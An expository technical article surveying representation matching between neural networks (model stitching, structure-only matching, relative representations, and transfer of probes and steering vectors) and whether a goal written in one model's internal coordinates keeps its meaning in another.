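# Matching AI models' representations by structure alone, and whether goals can be carried across

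## Goals, representations and matching without examples

Representation matching is the problem of pairing internal states that stand for the same thing in two separately trained neural networks. A rule that does this for every state is a correspondence. Engineers want correspondences so that they can join parts of existing models. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, add other uses, such as sharing knowledge between institutions whose data must stay private. Most methods learn the rule from examples that both networks have processed. Structure-only matching works without such examples and relies on the shape of each network's internal space. The interesting case for AI safety is a goal that a designer has written in one network's internal terms. A correspondence could carry that goal into another network, and it matters a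 great deal whether the goal still means the same thing there.

### Inputs as lists of numbers

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a vector. This vector is the layer's representation, or embedding, of the input. Its numbers can be read as the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Training tends to put inputs that the network should treat similarly near one another, so photographs of cats end up close together and away from photographs of cars.

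Two models can encode the same concept as lists of numbers whose entries don't correspond. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, gives the example of one model that encodes "fluffy Persian cat" as 512 numbers beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and another that encodes it as 2,048 numbers beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. Even retraining the same network changes the numbers. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, repeatedly trained a network that compresses images of handwritten digits to two numbers each and then reconstructs them. The digits' positions differed each time, but the distances between them stayed approximately the same.

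Part of the reason is that the orientation of a network's internal vectors cannot be worked out from its behaviour. If an engineer rotates every vector at one layer and adjusts the neighbouring weights to undo the rotation, the network's outputs do not change. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) describes a published tool, QuaRot, that does this to a network's main internal channel. Accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, help determine which orientation a network ends up with.

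A rotation is one kind of orthogonal map; reflections are another. Orthogonal maps leave every distance unchanged, where the distance between two vectors is the length of the straight line joining them. They also leave angles unchanged, and researchers often use angles to say how alike two representations are. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

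Suppose network A encodes two inputs as (3, 4) and (4, 3). Each vector has length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. If network B is a copy of A rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise, it encodes the same inputs as (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), and their cosine is still 0.96. But the cosine between the first input's vector in A and its vector in B is 0. Real embeddings look much like this. Moschella and colleagues compared about 20,000 English words in two published sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, and found that a word's two vectors had an average cosine of 0.01.

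### A goal written in coordinates

The goal content of a system is whatever determines, in the model's own terms, what the system pursues. It might be a reward function that scores each state, a target point, or a direction in which to push. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually simple example, in which the whole goal is one point. Its network learns from recorded video and actions in simulated control tasks to predict how its own representation of the scene will change with each action. To set a task, the user supplies a picture of the desired outcome. The network encodes that picture as a vector z_g, and a planner searches for the actions whose predicted final state z_H minimizes ‖z_H − z_g‖².

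The formula can still be computed after that point is copied into a second network with the same number of dimensions, but it then specifies a different goal. In the quarter-turn example, a goal at (3, 4) in A corresponds to (−4, 3) in B, so a planner that aims for (3, 4) in B will head for whatever B encodes there. A designer who knows the rotation can apply it to both the states and the goal. This leaves every distance to the goal unchanged, so the plans keep the same ranking. The rotation is the correspondence in this case, and without it the goal's coordinates don't identify the goal in B.

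Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, split game-playing networks into an encoder that turns frames into vectors and a controller that turns vectors into actions, then joined halves from separate training runs. In a driving game, an encoder and a controller that had both learned the same task against the same green background scored 175 on average when joined directly and 822 with a fitted map between them. The map helped less in a lunar-landing game, where it raised the average from −413 to 19, while intact agents scored 221. In both games, the vectors for matched frames had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 after mapping. A map can therefore score very well on geometric similarity and still be too imprecise for the task. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that even small mismatches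 hurt performance in the landing game.

Directions raise a further complication. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, work with directions inside language models that track a concept such as truthfulness. A direction can serve as a probe, which scores a text by how far its representation lies along the direction, or as a steering vector, which an experimenter adds to the model's internal state to change its output. Model A's direction "cannot be used in B directly", they point out, because the two spaces have different dimensions and axes. The two uses also need different translations. A steering vector is a displacement, so it goes forward through a map from A to B. A probe w is a scoring rule for A's states, so to score a state h of model B one first needs a map M from B back to A:

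w · (M h + b) = (Mᵀ w) · h + constant

If a map from the new model's states to the old one's multiplies by a matrix M and adds a fixed offset b, a probe with weights w on the old model becomes a probe with weights Mᵀw on the new one, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, translated probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Translated steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did of their performance in 11 of 12 model pairs, although nine of the 12 pairs were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand. A reward function is a scoring rule too, so translating one into a new model also requires a map from the new model's states to the old one's.

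### Three grades of help

How hard it is to find the map depends on what the two networks have in common besides their subject matter. With full paired data, both networks process the same large set of inputs, and ordinary regression can fit the map. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps this way on neutral text, with no labels for truthfulness or any other concept. If one expects the map to be orthogonal, the task becomes a Procrustes problem, which means stacking the paired vectors as the rows of two tables X and Y and finding the orthogonal map R that brings XR as close as possible to Y.

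Another approach needs only a small set of paired examples, called anchors, as shared reference points. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) extracts directions for behaviours from several source models, expresses them relative to the anchors, and rebuilds them in another language model using only that model's activations on the anchors. Ricciardi and colleagues made their anchors by recolouring frames, or by replaying the same actions in two versions of a game that started from the same random seed. Recolouring works only when the visual difference between the two versions is known and well defined, and replaying works only when the game is deterministic.

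Structure-only matching uses no paired data, labels or rewards. It starts from two clouds of points and must decide which point in one matches which point in the other. Maiorca ranks the kinds of help from strongest to weakest and puts distributional patterns last, as "the weakest but most general", just below a shared task or set of labels. In exchange for that generality, the method has to assume more about the geometry, above all that the two clouds have the same shape.

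That assumption has some support. A network's kernel is the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs, as that network measures them, and Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, conjecture that different networks are converging on a shared representation of the world and so on similar kernels. A matching program can exploit this by looking for the pairing of inputs that makes the two tables agree. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, write the quantity to minimise as

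L(π) = Σ (D¹(i, j) − D²(π(i), π(j)))²

where D¹ and D² hold the two systems' distances, π is a candidate pairing, and the sum runs over all i and j. A perfect match gives zero.

However, more than one pairing may give zero. A symmetry of a space is a rearrangement that moves at least one point but preserves the distances and how often each region occurs. If a space has a symmetry, applying it before the true correspondence gives a second rule that fits just as well. A correspondence is identifiable when the available information leaves only one candidate.

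### Three states on a line

Suppose a world has three states, which a model places at −1 (the left end), 0 (the middle) and 1 (the right end). The agent visits them equally often. Its goal is to reach the right end, so its reward is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. A second model of the same world also has three equally spaced states, each visited a third of the time. The problem is to match the states of the two models.

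There are six ways to pair three states with three states. Four of them put the middle state at an end, which turns a distance of 1 into 2 and a distance of 2 into 1, so each scores L = 4. The other two are the correct pairing and its reversal, which swaps the ends. Both score 0 because the distances and frequencies are the same from either side. A program that returns the reversal cannot detect the error, but the translated goal now gives its reward at the left end. An agent that starts in the middle and should step right will step left every time. This is worse than a noisy translation because the new goal rewards the state furthest from the intended one.

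Suppose instead that the agent spends 0.5 of its time at the left end, 0.3 in the middle and 0.2 at the right. Reversing the line would put 0.2 on the left and 0.5 on the right, which would not match the second model's visits. Only the correct pairing remains, so the correspondence is identifiable and the goal carries across correctly. Unequal spacing alone would also rule out the reversal. If the right end were at 1.5 instead of 1, the two gaps would differ, and reversing the line would change the distances.

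The more the frequencies differ, the fewer visits it takes to tell the ends apart. If the ends have frequencies of 0.5 and 0.2, a few dozen visits will usually show which is visited more often. If the frequencies are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the correspondence is still unique in principle, but the gap between the ends takes about a thousand visits to reach two standard errors.

The frequencies also have to be the same in both models, as Syrota and colleagues assume when they take both to describe a single source of data. Suppose the second model learned from an agent that preferred the right end, so its frequencies were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The reversed pairing now fits perfectly and the correct one does not, so the asymmetry that identified the correct pairing before now selects the wrong one. This is plausible when matching goals, since an agent's goal affects where it spends its time.

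Such symmetries also occur outside toy worlds. Xu and Kanan studied experiments that try to match one observer's colours to another's using only judgements of similarity. Nine hues spaced evenly around a colour wheel can all be shifted by one step without changing any distance between them. On a synthetic ring of such hues, searching 64 times as much did not help, while nine irregularly placed points were matched correctly every time. Adding more hues around the wheel did not help, but varying the colours' saturation and brightness did. Xu and Kanan then took 93 representations from 12 vision models, split each one's units into two halves and matched the halves against each other, so that they knew the right answer. With the evenly spaced hues, 75% of the matches failed badly, compared with 2% for nine colours chosen to avoid symmetry. None of the 93 representations was exactly symmetric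 under the original hues, so near-symmetry is evidently enough to make a matching program fail. Matching worked better for human observers than the evenly spaced hues would suggest, because people judge hue unevenly, which breaks the symmetry.

Some training methods make this matching harder. LeWorldModel's training includes a term that pushes its representations towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that is the same in every direction. Orthogonal maps, which are rotations and reflections, leave this distribution unchanged. To the extent that training reaches this target, the frequencies of representations can't be used to distinguish one rotation from another, and any help must come from finer detail. Syrota and colleagues prove exactly when a unique answer exists.

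### Whether the goal survives

The idea of carrying goals across by structure predates these experiments. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considered an agent that replaces its model of the world and must reinterpret its goal. He proposed using the structure of the two models to build a map φ from new states to old ones, so that a new state s gets the reward U(φ(s)), where U is the original reward function. In his test case, an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a four-square corridor learns that the corridor has five squares, and the translated reward falls on the rightmost square. The mirror-image problem does not arise there, since both models share the same actions and sensor signals, and the agent can see which end it has reached.

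Without the shared actions and sensors, the structure that two networks share may not be rich enough to fix one correspondence between them. Even if it is, that correspondence may not preserve a goal's meaning. De Blanc gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and which then adopts a quantum model that may contain no reference to atoms. Even a unique best match between the two models could leave the old goal with nothing definite to refer to.

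## Model stitching: joining the layers of two networks

Model stitching tests whether a simple correspondence exists between two networks' representations, which is useful to know before asking whether shape alone can identify one. An engineer cuts two trained networks in half, connects the lower half of one to the upper half of the other through a small new layer, and measures how well the combined network does the original task. If it does nearly as well as the network that supplied its upper half, then some simple map turns one network's representations into something the other can use. It is harder to tell whether that map pairs states that stand for the same thing.

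### The procedure

Take two image classifiers, A and B. From B, keep the layers up to some chosen depth, so that an image goes in and B's representation of it comes out. From A, keep the layers above that depth, which normally turn A's own representation into a label. Then put a new layer s, the stitching layer, between the two halves:

stitched model(x) = A_top( s( B_bottom(x) ) )

The engineer freezes both halves, so that none of their weights can change, and trains s alone on the original task with its labelled images. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as the error of the best such hybrid minus the error of A:

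penalty = minₛ L(A_top ∘ s ∘ B_bottom) − L(A)

Here L is the task error, and ∘ composes two functions, applying the one on the right first. If A mislabels 7% of test images and the hybrid mislabels 9%, the penalty is two percentage points. A penalty of zero or below means B's lower layers work with A's upper layers at least as well as A's own lower layers.

The stitching layer has to be weak, or it will compute what the experimenter wants to credit to B. Without a stitching layer, A's upper half cannot use B's numbers, even if the two networks differ only in the order of their units. But retraining A's whole upper half allows too much flexibility. Bansal and colleagues found that this can fail to distinguish a trained lower half from an untrained one with random weights. The usual compromise is an affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a fixed offset. The map applies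 the same matrix at every position in a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, and to every token (a word fragment or image patch) in a transformer. The next section describes a way to stitch with no trained layer.

An affine map is much less constrained than the orthogonal maps of the previous section, since it can stretch some directions and flatten others to zero. Bansal and colleagues count this as an advantage. Adding 1,000 columns of random numbers to a representation would lower its centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the overall similarity of two kernels from 0 to 1, even though the useful content is the same. A stitching layer can multiply the extra columns by zero. However, the result depends on the task, because the task determines which directions the layer may discard.

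### From "Franken-CNNs" to Anna Karenina

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers and called the hybrid networks "Franken-CNNs" (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). Lenc and Vedaldi kept the upper layers of AlexNet, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, and replaced its lower layers with those of three networks of similar design. One was trained on the same ImageNet photographs, one on Places (a collection of pictures of scenes), and one on a mixture of the two. AlexNet alone misclassifies 43% of the test images. Joining the halves without a trained stitching layer gave an error above 99%. With a trained stitching layer, the errors were as follows.

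| Cut after convolutional layer | Lower half trained on ImageNet | Lower half trained on both | Lower half trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

At the fifth layer, the penalty is 7 points for the network trained on the same photographs and 22 points for the one trained on scenes. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers encode images generically, while the fifth is more specific to the task.

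Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test a broader idea. They described two extreme possible outcomes of training. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every network ends up with its own internal representations, incompatible with those of other networks. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

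Their results favoured the second picture. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, starting the two networks in each pair from different random weights. The designs ranged from a five-layer convolutional network to a 164-layer one and a vision transformer. They could join the two networks at every layer with a penalty of at most about three points. When they joined networks that had learned ImageNet from labels to networks that had learned their features without labels, the penalty stayed within about five points. Layers from the first half of a network trained only to tell animals from objects worked as well in a ten-class network as the ten-class network's own layers. The same was true of a network trained with half of its labels replaced by random ones, but not of one trained entirely on random labels.

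Stitching sometimes improved a network, giving a negative penalty. When Bansal and colleagues put the lower layers of a network trained on 25,000 images under the upper layers of one trained on 10,000, the combined network outperformed the second one. Wider networks improved narrower ones in the same way. CKA cannot show this, since it measures only how similar two representations are. It fell as low as 0 between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images, even though the better network's layers worked well in the weaker one. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two measures by showing theoretically that the similarity of two kernels can bound the error after stitching. The bound holds in only one direction, so a low penalty does not show that the kernels are similar.

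As a control, Bansal and colleagues used a lower half with random, untrained weights. The penalty was high at the later layers, so the joint was not simply learning the task by itself, but the penalty was low at the first few layers. Success with an early cut, including the one in the first row of Lenc and Vedaldi's results, is therefore weak evidence that two trained networks have learned the same thing.

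### What a trained joint can hide

The main objection is that s is trained only to make the hybrid output the right label. It can therefore produce a vector different from the one A's own lower half would have produced for the same image, as long as A's upper half turns that vector into the right label.

Lenc and Vedaldi had already seen a sign of this in a related experiment that fitted maps to undo the effect of turning images upside down. From the third layer on, maps trained on labels gave much better classification than maps trained to reproduce the original features, even though the latter reproduced those features more closely.

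Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, showed the problem clearly by joining layers that should not match. They took 16 small residual networks, a common type of image classifier, and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, from every block of one network into every block of the other. A layer worked well in place of every layer that came earlier in the other network, measured as a fraction of total depth, though they had expected it to match only its counterpart and perhaps a neighbour or two. The output of a late layer could therefore go back into an early slot and pass through most of a network again with little harm. Random networks mostly did badly, as they should.

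Hernandez and colleagues offered two possible explanations. A late layer may still hold the information an early slot needs, at least about the class. Or the joint may be "hacking" the upper half by giving it unrealistic vectors that happen to produce the right answer. To test this, they trained a second set of joints to reproduce the upper network's own representation and compared the two sets. The outputs of the label-trained joints were usually further from that representation, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than they had hoped, and they did not claim to have settled the question.

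Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for hacking. They trained a detector for each layer of their networks to separate the layer's normal activity from abnormal activity, then stitched a network to itself. In an 18-layer residual network, feeding the output of the last of its eight blocks into the slot after the first block preserved essentially all of the accuracy. But the detector perfectly distinguished the stitched vectors from genuine ones, so the upper layers were classifying correctly from inputs unlike any that the first block produces.

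They also tested whether a label-trained joint would rate a given layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer of the same network. It did so in only 64% of cases for the residual networks and 24% for small vision transformers. Between two separately trained networks, the method picked out the corresponding layer 35% of the time for residual networks and 10% for transformers. Guessing among the transformers' 12 layers would have scored about 8%.

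The networks in these experiments had all learned the same task from the same pictures, so they may really have shared content that the method was only poor at locating. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, ruled out much of this explanation by stitching networks whose content they knew to be different. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits and trained one network on images where only the digit predicted the label, and another on images where only the colour did. They then joined the lower layers of the colour network to the upper layers of the digit network, training the joint on images where digit and colour both predicted the label. Whichever layer they joined the networks at, the hybrid was more accurate than the digit network alone.

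The colour network might still have passed some information about shapes upwards, so Smith and colleagues removed the shapes. They trained a lower half on plain coloured squares, joined it to the upper half of a network that had learned greyscale digits, and trained and tested the joint on coloured squares alone. The digit network scores 99% on digits. The hybrid scored 100% on colours at every layer where the networks were joined, even though its upper layers had learned to classify shapes.

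They then dropped the lower network and replaced its output with ten random vectors, one per class, adding noise to make thousands of examples of each. Stitched to the digit network, these vectors gave full accuracy. With an equivalent set for ImageNet, the hybrid scored 97% or more when the vectors entered at the third block or later, compared with 76% for the intact network on real photographs. It scored below 5% when they entered at either of the first two blocks.

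Smith and colleagues also joined an ImageNet network to one that recognises birds from pictures of their song. With the joint just before the birdsong network's final layer, the hybrid sorted ten kinds of ImageNet photograph with 88% accuracy. This is less surprising than it sounds, because only a linear classifier remains after the joint. Training the joint therefore amounts to fitting a new linear classifier to the ImageNet features. With the joint at the first block, accuracy was 15%.

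Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching works when the lower half has already sorted its inputs into well-separated clusters, whatever it used to sort them. Adding noise to make the random clusters overlap lowered accuracy, as this explanation predicts. Ten cluster centres in a space of hundreds of dimensions will almost always be in general position, so an affine map can send them to any ten targets. It can therefore realise any of the 3,628,800 ways to pair ten clusters with ten labels, and the training labels determine which one it learns. An orthogonal map lacks this freedom because it must preserve every distance.

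Smith and colleagues demonstrated this on a single network. They cut a digit classifier in two, rejoined the halves, and trained the joint with every label moved up by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The correct map is the identity, which changes nothing, but the joint learned the shifted map and, particularly at the later layers, matched the intact network's accuracy. A goal defined in the upper half's terms as "find eights" would have made this hybrid look for sevens.

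The experiments with coloured squares, random clusters and shifted labels all involve training the stitching layer on a task that the upper network never learned, and Smith and colleagues say they left the usual setting on purpose. Only the experiment with digits on coloured backgrounds keeps to the usual setting, and some shape information may have leaked through there. The results show that a low penalty cannot distinguish networks that share content from networks that merely separate the same classes, but they don't show that the networks Bansal and colleagues joined were different inside.

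There is less agreement about what a failure to stitch means. Balogh and Jelasity think label-trained stitching can still show that two representations are not similar, because representations that fail even this forgiving test can have little in common. Smith and colleagues disagree, because training may have missed a good map. They also found that success can depend on direction. The lower half of an ImageNet network worked when joined to the upper half of a network trained on pictures with misleading textures, but the reverse combination reached at most 49% accuracy, against 76% for the intact ImageNet network.

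### Replies

One reply is to train the joint without labels. Direct matching fits s so that s(B_bottom(x)) is as close as possible to A_bottom(x) for the same image x, and only then checks whether the hybrid performs. Balogh and Jelasity recommend it. In their tests, every layer was most similar to itself, and whenever direct matching gave a high similarity score, the stitched vectors registered as normal on their detectors. Direct matching identified corresponding layers across two residual networks 66% of the time, about twice as often as label-trained joints but less often than CKA, which did so 96% of the time. On vision transformers, direct matching did little better than guessing.

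Direct matching can also be too strict, because it penalises errors that barely affect the upper half's output as heavily as errors that change it a lot. Hernandez and colleagues could not get high accuracy from joints trained this way even after 30 passes through the data, whereas the label-trained joints took four.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, reply to Smith and colleagues more directly, accepting their criticism and trying to repair the test. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the lower network's representation at the cut is nearly the same as for the real image. The resulting synthetic image need not look like the real one. They then train the joint on the synthetic images, using the upper network's own responses to them as targets, and test the hybrid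 on ordinary images. If both networks rely on the same cues, the upper network will respond to a synthetic image much as it does to the real one, and the joint will work. If the upper network relies on cues that the lower network ignores, its responses to the synthetic images will be useless as training targets.

They joined the upper half of one CIFAR-10 network to the lower halves of four networks: the network itself, a copy retrained from different random weights, one that had learned its features without labels, and one trained on images in which a coloured pixel indicated the class. Ordinary stitching rated all four as highly similar in the deep layers. Under the new test, agreement fell faster for each lower half than for the one before it, and for the pixel network it quickly dropped to chance. The new test also separated networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered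 to cause mistakes) from ordinary ones, which earlier stitching work had found to be similar.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of true functional similarity to check the test against, and they studied only image classifiers. Another drawback for matching goals is that the test requires access to both networks on the same inputs and the ability to optimise new inputs for one of them, which is far more than structure-only matching has to work with.

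### Moving features and directions between language models

Work on language models has mostly used direct matching from the start. Paired data are easy to get by running the same text through both models and recording their internal states at each token. The harder test is whether something defined in one model's space still works in the other.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, paired a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. They trained two affine maps at once, "up" from the small model to the large one and "down" in the other direction. If a and b are the two models' states for the same token, the training loss is

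‖up(a) − b‖² + ‖down(b) − a‖² + α(‖down(up(a)) − a‖² + ‖up(down(b)) − b‖²)

where each term is an average over the vector's entries. The first two terms ask each map to hit its target, and the terms multiplied by α ask the maps to undo one another. To measure the damage, they compared how well the hybrid predicted the next word with how well the model that supplied its upper half did. The rise in prediction loss was:

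| Pair | Small into large | Large into small | Large into small and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | +27% | +17% | +4.7% |
| GPT-2 small and medium | +11% | +9.1% | +1.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | +39% | +8.3% | +13% |

The first column partly reflects the limits of the small model's lower half. The GPT-2 hybrid had a loss of 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07). The Gemma hybrid had a loss of 3.28, worse than either of the models it combined. The round-trip results overstate how good the map is, because any map that can be undone will survive a round trip, including the one that swapped the two ends of the three-state line in the previous section. Only the one-way columns test whether the map reaches the right place.

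Chen and colleagues then used the maps to transfer several kinds of tool between models, including sparse autoencoders and probes. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal state into a large set of candidate features, of which only a few are active at a time. One transferred from the 2B Gemma model to the 9B model left between 21% and 42% of the variance in the larger model's states unexplained, which is better than random but clearly worse than an autoencoder trained on the larger model. For the Pythia pair, starting from the transferred autoencoder saved roughly 30–50% of the computation needed to train a good one on the larger model. Probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's states, transferred better. Chen and colleagues mapped the larger Pythia model's states down to the smaller model and applied a probe trained on the smaller model's states. Averaged over eight datasets,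 its accuracy was similar to that of a probe trained on the larger model.

Steering vectors transferred less consistently. The researchers built vectors that push a model to answer in a particular language by subtracting its average state on English text from its average state on the matching text in that language. On average, these vectors still changed the language of the answers when moved between the two Gemma models, but individual vectors tended to keep either nearly all of their effect or almost none. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors meant to make a model follow general formatting instructions gave weaker results.

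Chen and colleagues also separated structural features, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, from semantic ones, such as one that responds to food. Structural features moved fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to move either well or badly. One feature switched off a certain attention head, a component that carries information between words, in GPT-2 small. After the move to GPT-2 medium, it still switched off a head but also switched another one on, and Chen and colleagues could not explain why. For a goal, these differences between features matter more than the average, since a goal usually depends on particular concepts, and those may move badly even when the overall score is good.

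Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose a reason why such maps should exist. They suppose that models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer (the rule that cuts text into tokens) draw on one universal set of features, and that each model's space is a linear projection of the universal feature space. Going from one model up to the universal space and then down into the other gives an affine map, provided that both models use the same features with the same strength. Bello and colleagues fitted such a map between the Gemma models and report that steering vectors from the smaller one kept their effect in the larger. In one example, a vector for talking about dogs changed the continuation of a passage about religion to one about a dog-catcher. They acknowledge that more than one map may fit, particularly when the smaller model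 has fewer dimensions. Two maps that give the same results on all the text used for fitting could still differ on a direction that the text rarely activates, and a steering vector may push the model along such a direction.

Stitched models can differ greatly in size. *VERS* (2026) takes a steering direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and uses linear maps to carry it to larger Qwen3 models, up to one with 235 billion. At every size tested, the direction shortened the models' reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs in which they expressed doubt, although the steering strength had to be adjusted for each model. The maps were much less successful for reading the larger models' internal states. A tool trained on the small model turns its internal state into a written explanation and then rebuilds the state from the text. The rebuilt states kept 63% of the variance on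 the small model but 33–39% on two larger models reached through the maps, and the explanations contained little that was specific to the larger model. A linear map can evidently preserve a steering direction while losing much of the other information in a model's internal state.

All of these pairs come from within a single family, whereas Sadeghi and Becker's translations crossed three. They also found that within a single model, the direction that best detects a concept is usually not the one that best changes it, which complicates any translation of a goal. They compared the two uses while holding constant how much the model's predictions on unrelated text changed. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close as the best probe's direction to the difference between the average state with the concept and the average state without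 it.

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction that best produces it. Suppose a concept shifts two coordinates by 1 each, but the second also varies for unrelated reasons, so its variance is 4 and the first's is 1. The difference in averages is (1, 1). The best linear detector divides each shift by that coordinate's variance and uses (1, 0.25), because the second coordinate is a less reliable sign of the concept. If a designer pushed the model along (1, 0.25), the second coordinate would move too little. So even a perfect map between two models doesn't determine which direction in the first one expresses the goal.

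A flexible map between two models might succeed only because it is flexible. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes steering experiments that guard against this by using only a rotation or reflection, fitted to one set of concepts and tested on others whose names share no word stem with the first set. It compares the translated vectors with the receiving model's own vectors, with random directions, and with vectors sent through a rotation fitted to deliberately mismatched concepts. The last comparison is the most valuable because if a map learned from wrong pairs steered the second model just as well, the success of the right pairs would not be evidence of shared meaning.

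## Relative representations: describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

A trained stitching layer can learn a map between two networks that they didn't already share, because the training labels determine where it sends each class. Moschella and colleagues avoid the layer by describing each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. Each network computes these similarities in its own space. If two networks arrange the same inputs in the same shape, the descriptions agree even though the coordinates differ. A classifier trained on one network's descriptions can then be used on the other's with no further training.

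### How the description works

Write e(x) for the vector that a network gives to input x, and choose k anchors a₁ to aₖ. The relative representation of x is its list of cosine similarities to the anchors:

r(x) = ( cos(e(x), e(a₁)), cos(e(x), e(a₂)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₖ)) )

A second network encodes the same anchors in the same order and computes its own list of similarities. Each list has one entry per anchor, so networks with different numbers of dimensions still produce lists of equal length.

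Suppose a network with two dimensions puts an input at (3, 4) and two anchors at (1, 0) and (4, 3). The input's cosine similarity is 3/(5 × 1) = 0.6 with the first anchor and 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96 with the second, so its relative representation is (0.6, 0.96). If a second network has the same arrangement, rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise and doubled in size, the input is at (−8, 6) and the anchors are at (0, 2) and (−6, 8). The cosine similarities are then 12/(10 × 2) = 0.6 and 96/(10 × 10) = 0.96, so the relative representation is the same.

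Rotating, reflecting or rescaling all the vectors together doesn't change the cosine between any two of them. Rescaling has no effect because multiplying every vector by the same number c multiplies the top and bottom of the cosine formula by c², which cancels.

Other changes do alter the result. If the second network had instead shifted every vector two units to the right, the result would be (0.78, 0.98). Moschella and colleagues point out that networks commonly contain normalisation steps that centre their vectors, which limits this problem. Stretching only one axis also changes the result. For example, doubling the first coordinate gives (0.83, 0.97). A later paper, *Relative Representations*, adds a normalisation step that keeps the description the same when the axes are stretched unequally or reordered.

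Relative representations also lose information. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so they get the same relative representation. That would matter for the planner in LeWorldModel, which scores a state by its distance from a target point, because a target at (3, 4) would be indistinguishable from one at (6, 8). Using too few anchors loses more information. With (1, 0) as the only anchor, (3, 4) and its mirror image (3, −4) both have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

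### Tests on separately trained networks

Moschella and colleagues first returned to the two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, in which a word's two vectors had an average cosine of 0.01. Describing each word by its similarity to 300 randomly chosen anchor words raised the average to 0.86. When they used a word's description in one set to search the other, the same word usually ranked first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other (1 would mean it always ranked first). But when they listed the ten nearest neighbours of a word's description in each set, only 34–39% of the words that appeared in at least one list appeared in both.

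They then trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, on four image collections. For each collection, they did five training runs from different random starts and joined the compressing half of one run to the rebuilding half of another. Relative representations raised the average error of intact networks from 1.6 to 2.8 but cut that of joined networks from 101 to 8.2. Image classifiers that learned from relative representations also scored slightly lower, by at most 0.2 points on three collections and about two points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs.

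To test transfer across languages, Moschella and colleagues took four language models, each pretrained on a single language. They trained a classifier on the English model's representations to tell good Amazon reviews from bad ones. They then replaced the English model with the Spanish, French or Japanese one and gave it reviews in that language, which the classifier had never seen. For anchors, they used either English reviews translated with Google Translate or 768 Wikipedia sentences that exist in all four languages. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale to 100.

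| Language of the reviews | Ordinary representations | Relative, translated reviews as anchors | Relative, Wikipedia sentences as anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (no swap) | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

With ordinary representations, scores after a swap were about what guessing would give. Relative representations recovered most of the English performance for Spanish, but well under half of the gap for Japanese. Wikipedia anchors worked almost as well as review anchors, and slightly better for Japanese, even though encyclopedia sentences have little to do with shopping. Anchors evidently don't need to come from the task, as long as both models can encode them sensibly.

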